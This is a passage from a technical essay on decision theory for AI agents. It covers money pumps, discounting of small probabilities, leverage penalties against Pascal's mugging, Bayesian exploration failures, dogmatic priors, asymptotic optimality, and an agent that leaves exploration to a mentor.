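A money pump is a series of choices that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Kosonen thinks money pumps may be the hardest problem for every version of small-probability discounting. Combining two gambles can push a probability below the discounting threshold, and learning the outcome of one can bring it back above. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew in advance what choices it would face.

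Suppose a green light on the machine has a 1-in-100 chance of coming on. If it does, the agent can either collect a bonus of 10 units or enter a string that then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying a million. The threshold is again 1 in 10,000.

Once the light is on, the chance of winning the million is above the threshold and worth 1,000 units, so the agent will enter the string. Before the light comes on, the overall chance is only 1 in 100,000, which the agent ignores. It values the bonus at 0.1 units and can predict that it will later forgo the bonus for something it now considers worthless. It should therefore give up, say, 0.05 units to have the keys disconnected, although it could have secured the bonus without giving up anything by not pressing them.

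Kosonen examines one repair called resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it. A resolute agent decides at the start to take the bonus if the light comes on, and then does so. It avoids giving up the 0.05 units, but it must refuse a string that it values at that point at 100 times the bonus.

The problem remains if an agent ignores outcomes it knows will not happen, instead of outcomes below a probability threshold. In Kosonen's example, someone holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers. They know that another ticket, which needs all seven, will not win. If they learn that five numbers are correct, they no longer know that the other two are wrong, so they would swap tickets. They would therefore pay beforehand to prevent the swap.

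Fanatics can fall into a similar trap. Kosonen describes someone who holds a St Petersburg gamble with one extra life added to every prize. Whatever prize they win, they would trade it and $100 for a new St Petersburg gamble without the extra life. Knowing this, they pay $50 in advance to prevent the trade. The trap requires a gamble that is better than every one of its possible prizes, which bounded expected utility rules out.

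### Would a discounting agent search the lock?

An agent that uses Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold and judges strings one at a time never tries any, because no string's probability ever rises above one in a million. But a plan to test all 2^20 strings has a 50 per cent chance of success, far above any proposed threshold. If the agent judges the search as a whole and has a horizon of 42 million steps, it should carry out this plan, just as it would if it did not discount small probabilities.

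Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would not exclude the strings either way, because each has a probability of about 1 in 2.1 million. With strings of 50 keys, the result would again depend on whether the threshold was applied to each string or to the full search. If a probability of one half were spread evenly over these strings, each would fall just below the threshold, while the full search would still have a 50 per cent chance of success, though it would need an astronomically long horizon.

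Defenders of discounting would most plausibly judge the search as a whole. Otherwise they would have to accept that a single agent who controlled all million defence systems, and could fire them one after another, should never fire the first. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, offers a more general reason: we should make each decision in light of the series it belongs to. But Zhao uses this to defend maximising expected value, though in the lock example the two approaches lead to the same search.

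They differ only if the agent reconsiders its plan during the search. The chance that any remaining string works becomes negligible when 104 strings are left under Buffon's threshold, and when seven are left under Condorcet's. A discounting agent that keeps reassessing the rest of its search would therefore test more than a million strings and then give up just before the end.

In 1732 Bernoulli suggested combining his rule of ignoring tiny probabilities with a limit on the usefulness of money. In the lock example, a moderate cap on utility would make Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion redundant for single attempts. At that probability, an attempt that gives up ten units is worth making only if the prize exceeds 2 × 10^16 units, which is more than a moderate cap would allow. Buffon's threshold changes the agent's behavior even in the original example, with its horizon of a million steps,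 but it rules out a good bet. The agent would ignore a string with a 1-in-12,000 chance of doubling the reward, even though trying it would gain about 42 units on average for the ten given up.

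## Does it help to penalise hypotheses that give the agent great influence?

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that an agent should assign a lower prior probability to any hypothesis that gives it unusual influence over other people, with the reduction growing in proportion to the number of people affected. This leverage penalty changes the agent's beliefs, whereas a cap on utility changes what the agent wants and small-probability discounting changes how it acts on its beliefs.

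The argument for the penalty starts with a world of N people in which one person decides what happens to all the others. Someone who knows only that she lives in this world should give herself a 1-in-N chance of being that person. The penalty on the prior is then of the same order as the utility at stake, according to LessWrong's entry on Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) extends the count to shared responsibility. Suppose at most ten people can share responsibility for a decision, and at most ten such decisions settle any one person's fate. In a population of a trillion, there are then at most 100 trillion pairs of a decider and an affected person. Anyone who decides the fate of a billion people accounts for a billion of these pairs, so at most 100,000 people, or one in ten million, can do so. In general, the fraction of people who can decide the fate of N people is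 at most 100/N.

The penalty stops the mugger from gaining by promising to save more lives. Suppose that, before any penalty, his story has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. If he promises to save 1,000 lives, paying him saves a millionth of a life on average. If he promises to save 10^100 lives, paying him saves 10^91 on average. If the agent also divides the probability by the number of lives promised, paying him saves a billionth of a life on average in both cases, because the number promised cancels out.

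The agent still needs the Solomonoff prior's penalty on complexity. If the agent gave every promise to save N lives a probability of exactly 1/N, each would be worth one life on average, and infinitely many such promises are possible, so the sum would still diverge. With both penalties, a hypothesis with a program of b bits contributes at most about 100 × 2^(−b) lives, and the sum is finite. De Blanc's theorems do not apply to such a prior, because they require a computable lower limit on the probability of each hypothesis. No such limit exists here, since the payoffs grow faster than every computable function and the probabilities shrink in proportion to them.

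The leverage penalty is a separate assumption, because it doesn't follow from the fact that the probabilities of all possible population sizes add up to 1. That fact only forces most large numbers to have tiny probabilities. A prior can still give a one-in-a-million chance to a population of a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100), and almost no chance to nearby numbers. The Solomonoff prior favours easily described numbers in this way.

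### How much evidence would the agent need?

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so an agent with a prior of 1/N needs about log₂ N bits to reach even odds. Yudkowsky first considers a case that might be realistic, in which the part of the universe humans can reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for whether it does. Under the penalty, the prior probability of being in their position is about 10^(−68), which takes 226 bits to overcome. Our eyes send the brain about a million bits per second, so looking around a room could be enough, provided that hardly anyone except early humans ever has such an experience.

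A promise to save a googolplex lives is different, because the agent would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory evidence could never favour a hypothesis by more than 10^(10^26) to one, or about 3.3 × 10^26 bits. This limit is generous, since his assumptions of a million sensory bits per second, each with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, give only about 10^17 bits of evidence.

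In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears a fiery gap in the sky after the agent refuses him. People in the next street see it too and scream. The agent now accepts that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but remains certain that the mugger will not save a googolplex people. Yudkowsky calls this agent a Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

A few days later, a colleague shows the agent some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex lives, and people alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves. The agent therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit. This seems worse than refusing the mugger, because the agent is rejecting well-supported physics over what people might one day do with it.

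A passer-by who overhears the mugger should be nearly as sceptical as the person he is talking to. The penalty seems to let her believe him when that person cannot, because she has no influence over the googolplex lives unless she offers to pay. But in a world of N people, hardly anyone is within earshot of the one person whose choice affects those lives, so being within earshot is almost as improbable as being that person.

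### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed that the agent might pay the mugger even though it still disbelieves him. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is honest. The probability that he will save N people then rises from 1/N to a billion/N, so paying five dollars saves a billion lives on average. The agent's willingness to pay now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever, and he was uneasy about an agent that pays while almost certain that its money will do no good.

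Critics of the penalty use a side bet to show why the agent's disbelief still matters. Suppose the mugger, with the sky still open, says that if he is telling the truth, a certain horse will win tomorrow's race. Many people would place a small bet on that tip at long odds. The agent would not, because it gives the mugger's claim a probability of only a billion/N, and the winnings from an ordinary bet do not grow with N. For the same reason, it could not use the dark-energy equations to predict what a telescope will see.

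Yudkowsky's preferred response is that an agent should question its prior when it sees strong evidence for something it considered practically impossible. If it gave a claim a probability of 10^(−100) and then saw evidence that favoured the claim by 10^10 to one, Bayes' rule would raise the probability only to 10^(−90). If the agent instead revises its prior, it makes what Yudkowsky calls a super-update. He says that he would listen carefully to the mugger if the sky really opened.

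In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the mugger replies that Yudkowsky should therefore pay now. If evidence of at most 10^(10^26) to one could persuade him, he must already give the mugger's claim a probability of at least 10^(−10^26), and 3↑↑↑3 lives easily make up for that. Yudkowsky admits that his refusal is logically incoherent, but attributes this to limited computing power. A mind that cannot work out everything its beliefs imply may learn from an event that its prior was a mistake. He insists that the event has to happen, not just be imagined.

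This defence is weak, because the agent has already worked out how it would respond to the event. Its present probability that the mugger is honest should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. If it thinks there is a 10^(−12) chance of seeing the sky open, and would then think there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger was honest, its present probability must be at least 10^(−15). At that probability, a promise of a googolplex lives is worth far more than five dollars. The agent can keep the leverage penalty or plan to make the super-update, but it cannot consistently do both. Yudkowsky still knew of no better prior than one that combined the leverage and complexity penalties, although he called the problem wide open.

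Another reply is to drop the penalty and consider what a policy of paying would encourage. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and an agent known to pay for bare promises would encourage people to make them. Tearing open the sky presumably takes more effort than five dollars is worth, so a mugger who has done it has little reason to lie. The agent can therefore refuse at first and pay once the sky opens, which is probably what most people would do. But encouraging swindlers does only limited harm, and a 10^(−15) chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs it unless utility is bounded. The reply also doesn't apply to the lock example, because the machine does not choose its strings to exploit the agent's policy.

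### What if the agent has many copies?

Hanson's argument assumes that chance determines who ends up with influence. Suppose instead that a powerful being approaches just one of N copies of the agent, offers no evidence, and kills the other copies if that one refuses to pay. If the agent chooses a single policy for all its copies, a policy of paying saves nearly N lives in this world. The 1/N factor disappears because the policy works whichever copy is approached.

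A defender of the penalty can point to an equally large world that has no such beings, but where ordinary swindlers approach one copy in ten billion. Paying then wastes five dollars N/10^10 times. This world is so much more probable than the first that refusing may be the better policy overall. But another world could have N² copies, N of whom meet an honest mugger and each decide the fate of N others. Considering that world favours paying again, and then considering a world of N² copies with only swindlers favours refusing. The recommendation keeps changing as the agent considers larger worlds.

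Yudkowsky describes a picture of reality that would stop this, though he was openly unsure about it. In this picture, every computable world exists to some degree, its weight, which is set by the length of its program and shared equally among its inhabitants. Each person in a world of N people then has only 1/N of that world's weight, so larger worlds don't dominate the calculation. If the agent values lives in proportion to their weight, the picture also comes close to bounding its utility, because the total weight is finite however many people there are.

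### A mugger who adapts to the penalty

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a more cautious Pascal. He puts the chance of the mugger delivering x days of bliss at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day to him. He also has to guess what the mugger will promise, and he gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2^x. Averaged over all possible promises, the offer is worth about two billionths of a day, so he keeps his wallet.

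The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has 2^x other people silently promise Pascal x days whenever the mugger does. The number of promises now cancels the factor of 1/2^x, so each large value of x adds almost a millionth of a day to the expected payoff. Since there is no largest x, the total is infinite. Pascal objects that the Boss's scheme has only a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being real, but the total is still infinite after dividing by 1,000 quadrillion.

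Pascal can make the sum finite again by replacing x in his formula with 2^x. The mugger objects that this change is ad hoc, because Pascal was satisfied with his first formula until he stood to lose money by it. The mugger can also always describe a Boss with even greater powers.

Pascal's first formula fails because it penalises each promise separately. If he divided his probability by the total number of days offered by everyone, the Boss's scheme would gain the mugger nothing. But he would need an independent reason to use the total, and Hanson's argument does not provide one, because all the bliss goes to Pascal and so nobody else's fate depends on his choice.

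Hiller and Hasan ultimately rely on two other arguments instead of a penalty. The first, voiced by a stranger, is that one of the mugger's associates might reward Pascal just as generously for refusing, and Pascal has no reason to consider this less likely. This argument faces the same difficulty as other appeals to cancellation, since the opposing probabilities would have to match almost exactly. The second is that a being with such powers would hardly need to take someone's wallet, so the attempted mugging is evidence against the mugger's story. This is a good reason to lower the story's probability, but it does not make the probability fall in proportion to the promised reward.

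### Does the leverage penalty apply to the lock?

In its original form, the penalty does not protect an agent at the lock. Under the hypothesis that a string multiplies the agent's own reward by 10^1,000, the agent gains no influence over anyone else, so the penalty has no large number of people to divide by. The expected gain from trying the string in the earlier example is still more than 10^689 units. An agent with this penalty could ignore a string that might give one unit each to 10^1,000 strangers, yet try an equally simple one that might give the agent itself 10^1,000 units.

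Yudkowsky also broadens the penalty by counting causal nodes, the points in a world's network of causes and effects, instead of people. In a finite network, only a small fraction of nodes can have a unique influence over N others. This version covers some promises that benefit only the agent. Living for N extra days involves at least N events, and a pleasure N times as intense as any ordinary one might require a vastly larger brain.

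A numerical reward can be enormous without involving many events. The number 10^1,000 takes only about 3,300 binary digits to store. If each digit counts as one node, the penalty divides the prior by a few thousand, while the payoff is 10^1,000. The broader version therefore works for an agent that values lives or experiences, but not for a version of AIXI whose rewards are numbers of unlimited size.

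### Penalising the payoff itself

A more direct remedy is to lower a hypothesis's prior in proportion to its payoff, regardless of who benefits. Suppose a hypothesis uses b extra bits to specify a string that multiplies the lever's reward by M, and the agent gives the hypothesis a prior of 2^(−b)/M. The expected gain from trying the string is then below 2^(−b) × 0.5H, however large M is. The string is therefore worth trying only if b is below log₂(H/n), the same limit as when rewards had a cap.

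The usual objection to the penalty is that it is motivated reasoning, since the agent adopts a belief because it dislikes the consequences of the alternative. One defence compares the penalty to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. An agent that initially gave every sequence of coin tosses the same probability would learn nothing from 99 heads in a row. Some preference among hypotheses has to come before the evidence, and we accept Occam's razor partly because we could not learn without it. On this view, a prior against vast payoffs is justified similarly, because we could not make sensible decisions without it.

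The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but usefulness does not determine which prior to choose. Dividing by M² would also deter the mugger, as would a prior that penalised every string except one chosen arbitrarily. The remedy also has no effect when the agent knows the probabilities, as in the devil's trades described by Beckstead and Thomas.

A payoff penalty can also distort beliefs about ordinary events. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next pull of the lever pays one unit or a million. If the agent applies the penalty to each outcome, it will think the million has only about a one-in-a-million chance. It can avoid this by penalising general hypotheses instead of single outcomes, which lets it learn that the coin is fair. But it will still need about 20 extra bits of evidence to accept that a new technology is a million times as valuable as the old one, even if the two are equally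 plausible otherwise.

Such a penalty makes the agent's beliefs about the world depend on its goals. An agent that valued a googolplex future lives would reject the dark-energy equations, while one that did not care about those lives could accept them on the same evidence. If the penalty covered losses as well as gains, the agent would also be most sceptical of warnings about the worst accidents.

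### Penalising computation time

Yudkowsky's 2007 post on Pascal's mugging considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation time or memory. Simulating N separate people takes at least about N steps, so dividing a hypothesis's prior by its running time would offset the number of lives at stake. Unlike a payoff penalty, this would not make the agent's beliefs depend on what it values.

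Yudkowsky called the idea a hack and doubted that explanations that need more computation are less likely to be true. The idea would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop needs much less computation than real galaxies. It would also favour a rough simulation of his own mind over a universe governed by quantum physics.

The penalty against quantum physics could be enormous. The most direct way to simulate 300 interacting two-state particles on an ordinary computer requires tracking 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90. That count doubles with each extra particle, and a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. If no faster method existed, an exact quantum description of that gram would start with a penalty of more than 10^22 bits. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, a person could receive only 10^17 bits of evidence in a century, so an agent with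 that much evidence could not be convinced that the description was true.

A penalty on computation time also does little to discourage testing strings on the lock. A program can write out 10^1,000 in a few thousand steps, which lowers the hypothesis's prior by only about 12 bits. The time needed to write a larger reward grows only with its number of digits, so the payoff grows much faster than the penalty. The penalty would offset the larger payoff only if each additional unit of reward took at least one more step to deliver, and standard AIXI already ensures that by capping the reward at each step at 1.

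## When does a Bayesian agent explore too little, and what does forced exploration cost?

The remedies described so far are meant to keep an agent from testing too many improbable hypotheses. A prior can also make an agent test too little, and even an agent with a sensible prior will sometimes permanently abandon the better option.

The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two slot machines. Suppose the first machine always pays 0.5 and the second pays either 1 or nothing. The agent thinks the second machine is equally likely to be good, paying three times in four, or bad, paying one time in four. Each payout triples the odds that the machine is good, and each failure divides them by three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the second machine until failures outnumber payouts by two. The machine then has a 10 per cent chance of being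 good, too low to justify another try, so the agent plays the first machine from then on. If the second machine is good, the agent has a one in nine chance of permanently abandoning it.

The mistake is permanent because playing the first machine gives no evidence about the second. Once the agent stops experimenting, the second machine's Gittins index stays below the sure payoff, so the optimal strategy in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) never returns to it.

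A longer horizon makes the mistake rarer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent waits until failures outnumber payouts by four, and the chance of abandoning a good machine falls to one in 81. At 0.999, it waits until they differ by six, and the chance falls to one in 729. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, this kind of failure depends on discounting, since F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the Gittins rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

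Economists call this failure incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974) introduced it to economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to eventually learn everything about demand, and showed that a seller with a finite set of possible prices generally is not. Andrew McLennan later found that learning can also be incomplete when the seller may charge any price.

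Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so sales at that price can never show which is right. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, and thinks only about the next customer, will charge 1 forever. The best price is 0.78 if the first formula is right, which would bring in 9 per cent more revenue, or 1.33 if the second is right, which would bring in 7 per cent more. They show that two modified versions of this short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. Forced exploration loses little revenue here because a bad price affects only one sale.

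Incomplete learning is also a minor problem for most ordinary bandits. In a trial that assigns 3,000 patients to two treatments, the Bayes-optimal design produces on average about five fewer successes than always using the better treatment, according to the survey. Giving each treatment to half the patients would produce about 500 fewer.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter constructed a prior that makes the failure far worse. They take any computable policy π and add one environment to an ordinary universal prior. While the agent follows π, this environment behaves exactly as the universal prior predicts. After the first departure from π, it gives zero reward forever. The resulting dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/(1 + ε) and the universal prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε), for some small ε. The mixture still gives weight to every computable environment, so it is also universal.

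With ε = 0.1, the agent starts out 91 per cent sure that any departure from π will ruin it. It is still 91 per cent sure after a million steps of following π. Bayes' rule shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes, and these two make the same predictions for as long as the agent follows π.

Whether the agent obeys depends on how much reward it expects from π. Let V be the reward per step, after discounting, that the universal prior predicts for π. Departing from π earns nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 per step if it isn't, so

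value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

With ε = 0.1, departing from π is worth at most about 0.09, so the agent follows π as long as V is above 0.1. It may depart only when it expects so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

Suppose π is the policy "always pull the lever" in the lock example, and it earns a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent with this prior will never press a key. This holds even if the universal part of its prior assigned probability 1 to a particular string doubling the reward, because entering the string would still have a value of at most 0.09 per step. A longer horizon does not help, because it increases the value of pulling the lever in the same proportion.

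A much weaker fear is enough to prevent a single test of a long-shot hypothesis, as with the machine that might break on any attempt. But if the agent is unsure only whether touching the keys disables the lever at all, it might still begin a long search, because it would learn from the first key press whether the fear was justified.

Leike and Hutter also apply the dogmatic prior to a prediction task that pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit. If the policy π gets every third bit right, it earns about 0.33 per step, so an agent with ε = 0.1 will follow it. The agent then does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right. In a bandit problem, the same kind of prior can keep an agent on any machine with an expected payout above zero.

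A programming language that produces such a prior can be fairly easy to translate to and from an ordinary one. With ε = 0.1, ordinary programs need only about four extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. Defining the dogmatic language within the ordinary one takes more bits, mainly to describe π and ε, but a policy such as "always pull the lever" has a short description. Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic language unnatural. They also point out that a rule against languages that are hard to translate would still require someone to choose the reference language for measuring that difficulty.

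Another of their constructions removes the agent's preferences altogether. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, every program begins with m extra bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse. All reversal patterns have the same weight, so every policy has the same expected reward and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This prior is more contrived, since even its shortest program has to be more than m bits long.

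Dogmatic priors can affect any Bayesian agent whose possible environments include permanent ruin. Leike and Hutter note an exception for a class of ergodic environments, in which the agent can always return to any state from any other. There, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually behaves optimally if its effective horizon also grows without limit.

### What would it take to be optimal in the end?

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would at least do well on average in the long run. Laurent Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). His proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring in at least some environments, and so can miss a better option that it has not ruled out.

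*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and divides the rest among the possible starting steps, with 1/4 on step 0 and less on each later one. Its discount factor is 0.9.

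At step 0, trying action 1 and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that action 1 will ever produce reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46 per step, so the agent never makes one. By the same calculation, a failure at step 8 would be enough to stop it from trying again. If action 1 starts producing reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on.

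Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards that rule out such behaviour. Both use the gap, at each step, between the discounted reward the agent will get from then on and the most any policy could get from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, this gap shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far does. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

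Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments, at least with computable discounting. Their argument closely resembles the lock example. Pressing "up" gives a reward of 0.5, and pressing "down" gives nothing. To meet the standard, the agent must eventually stop pressing "down" many times in a row, because each long run takes up a large part of its horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 downs is already too long to keep repeating.

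Suppose a second environment is identical until the agent has made its last long run. After that point, another run of 29 downs would unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it never makes that run and continues to get at most 0.5 per step. A policy that unlocked the reward would get about 0.75 per step after allowing for the delay.

This proof depends on knowing when the agent will make its last long run of exploration, so it need not apply to an agent that explores at random. The chance of starting a run at each step can approach zero even though the agent will certainly make more runs. Cohen and colleagues report that an agent called Inq meets the strong standard in this way under ordinary discounting.

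The agent Lattimore and Hutter constructed meets the weak standard under ordinary discounting. At step t, it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about log t steps. The rest of the time, it acts on the first environment in a fixed list that fits everything it has seen. In its first million steps, it makes about 14 bursts, which take about 100 steps in total.

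This guarantee has very little practical value at the lock. If the bursts consist only of random key presses and the machine responds to any 20 in a row, the agent would need more than 10^600 steps before it could expect to have entered a particular string once. The agent is also uncomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that every deterministic agent that meets the weak standard must be. If a program determined the agent's actions, another program could predict each one and reward the agent only for doing something else.

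Both standards also compare the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal. For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard. They add that BayesExp, an agent that meets it, has to take exploratory actions that it knows will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous.

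### An agent that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that this danger follows from guaranteeing asymptotic optimality in every computable environment. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent with the guarantee would have to test such a possibility.

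Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent enters a certain string on the lock exactly three times and never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever if the agent enters the string a fourth time. In that environment, the agent permanently does worse than it could, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of failures, so the agent must enter the string infinitely often. It must also repeat every other computable course of action of any fixed length infinitely often, as long as the situation where that course could start keeps recurring.

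The argument leaves out the agent's prior. An ordinary Bayesian agent tests a long-shot hypothesis only if it is probable enough for the payoff to justify the test. Under this argument, the agent has to test even the hypothesis that the millionth attempt will work after 999,999 failures, just because some program describes it.

The theorem follows from this repetition. Suppose that in some recurring situation, a certain course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. After 500 attempts, the agent's chance of having survived is below 0.7 per cent, and with infinitely many attempts it is zero. So either the agent is eventually destroyed or the opportunity stops recurring. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity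 to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only opportunities that keep coming up in a fixed share of all steps.

The proof needs Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that the agent's prospects in the true environment never approach the maximum reward at every step. An agent that already expected nearly the maximum forever would lose almost nothing by ignoring a promise of more. The assumption holds at the lock if no string works, because the lever never gives a reward above 0.5. If a string doubles the reward to 1, an agent that has found it can stop exploring without breaking its guarantee. The known agents that meet either standard, including Inq and BayesExp, try everything even when the assumption is false.

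The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. An agent that explores as rarely as the one built by Lattimore and Hutter might survive far longer than any real machine. The theorem does not cover AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. It also does not cover an agent whose guarantee applies only to ergodic environments, since that agent need not allow for every computable possibility.

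Cohen and colleagues use "incapacitated" in their title for an agent that can no longer destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its freedom for this to be true, just as mental hospitals restrict access even to pens. But they accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. An engineer could also keep an agent from destroying itself with a well-placed barrier that hardly affects anything else it does.

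### Leaving exploration to a mentor

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or another machine. It need not be particularly good at the task, but it must be trustworthy enough not to cause the disasters the designers are worried about.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might follow. For each number of steps m, it calculates how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor acts for that long. It divides this expected information gain by m, multiplies the result by a constant and caps it at 1. The probability of handing control to the mentor is a weighted sum of these numbers, with less weight on longer periods. The sum includes estimates from recent steps, so that a mentoring period worth starting has a good chance of continuing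 to its end.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for Mentee, assuming a bounded effective horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's true policy. The probability that Mentee asks for help approaches zero, because it has only a finite amount of information to gain. Mentee also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Once it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor's policy, it would notice if its own policy earned less and would switch to the mentor's.

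The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose in about 7 per cent of steps.

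This is a weak test of the rule for when to ask for help. Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were, while the other agents had to find them on their own, so almost any sensible use of the mentor might have beaten them. The result does show that an agent can outperform a mentor whose only skill is avoiding disaster.

Mentee's guarantees do not make it safe either. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its own posterior, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a wrong generalisation could still lead it into a trap. At the lock, it would enter any string that was worth testing under its posterior, even if the mentor had never touched the keys. If its posterior favours the lever and its mentor only pulls the lever, Mentee may never discover a string that works. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs* design addresses the first problem by combining a mentor with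 a prior under which novelty is expected to be dangerous.

### More exploration or a better prior?

Researchers disagree about what the dogmatic prior shows is wrong with the agent. One response is to keep the prior and add exploration. Lattimore and Hutter expect that AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal if it explored in bursts as their own agent does, and Leike and Hutter agree that extra exploration can lessen the problem. The other response is to look for a prior under which a Bayes-optimal agent would already explore a reasonable amount.

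The argument for forced exploration is that nobody knows how to write down the right prior, but a period of forced exploration can correct many different bad ones. Suppose engineers take control of a dogmatic agent at the lock and press a single key. The lever still gives its reward afterward, so the agent immediately drops its belief that any key press leads to ruin. With enough varied experience of this kind, agents with very different priors should come to agree about most of what matters.

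But forced exploration corrects only the beliefs it tests. A prior could give most of its weight to an environment in which key presses are harmless during training and disastrous afterwards. It could also attach an enormous reward to an action that no engineer would dare to try, such as blowing up the nearest power station. Training would not correct either belief, so forced exploration helps only if the prior was fairly sensible to begin with.

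The right amount of exploration also depends on what the agent believes about the dangers. For example, two theories of physics might fit all existing evidence, and an experiment that would distinguish them might destroy the world if the first were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, so no general rule about how often to explore can settle the question. An agent with a good prior would need no separate rule for exploration.

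Supporters of added exploration can answer that no good prior is available. Leike and Hutter found no way to define a natural programming language without making an arbitrary choice. An ordinary language with no special provision for hells would probably not produce a dogmatic agent, but this is a guess. It may be easier to find an exploration rate that works with most priors than a prior that works without added exploration.

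Both sides seem to be right about different environments. Extra exploration protects against a bad prior and does little harm when mistakes are reversible, as in a game that restarts or a price quoted to one customer. But when mistakes can be permanent, someone has to use prior knowledge, either the agent's or a mentor's, to judge which tests are survivable before anyone runs them. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck, and they hope that the child will know which experiments are too dangerous by the time it leaves home.

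## How do standard exploration rules treat improbable hypotheses?

Comparing whole policies takes so much computation that most learning systems use simpler rules to decide when to explore. These rules lead to very different numbers of tests on the lock. Suppose again that the agent gives probability 0.5 to "no string works" and spreads the rest evenly over the 2^20 strings. Its horizon is a million steps, far short of the 33 million at which a Bayes-optimal agent would start testing, so the best plan under this prior is to pull the lever and leave the keys alone.

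### Random exploration

Under the simplest rule, the agent takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. If ε is 0.05 and there are three actions, the agent has a one-in-60 chance at each step of randomly pressing the key it needs. Entering a given string takes 20 of these random presses in a row, which happens about once in 4 × 10^35 steps. The agent also presses a useless key on one step in 30, and so loses about 17,000 units of reward over a million steps.

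Random exploration works better in bursts. An agent that enters 20 random keys at a time has a 2^(−20) chance per attempt of hitting the right string. If one string works, the agent needs about a million attempts on average to find it, twice as many as an agent that tries the strings in order without repeating any. Neither the probability that a string works nor the size of the promised payoff affects how often the agent tries it, so a mugger could not influence its exploration.

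### Optimism

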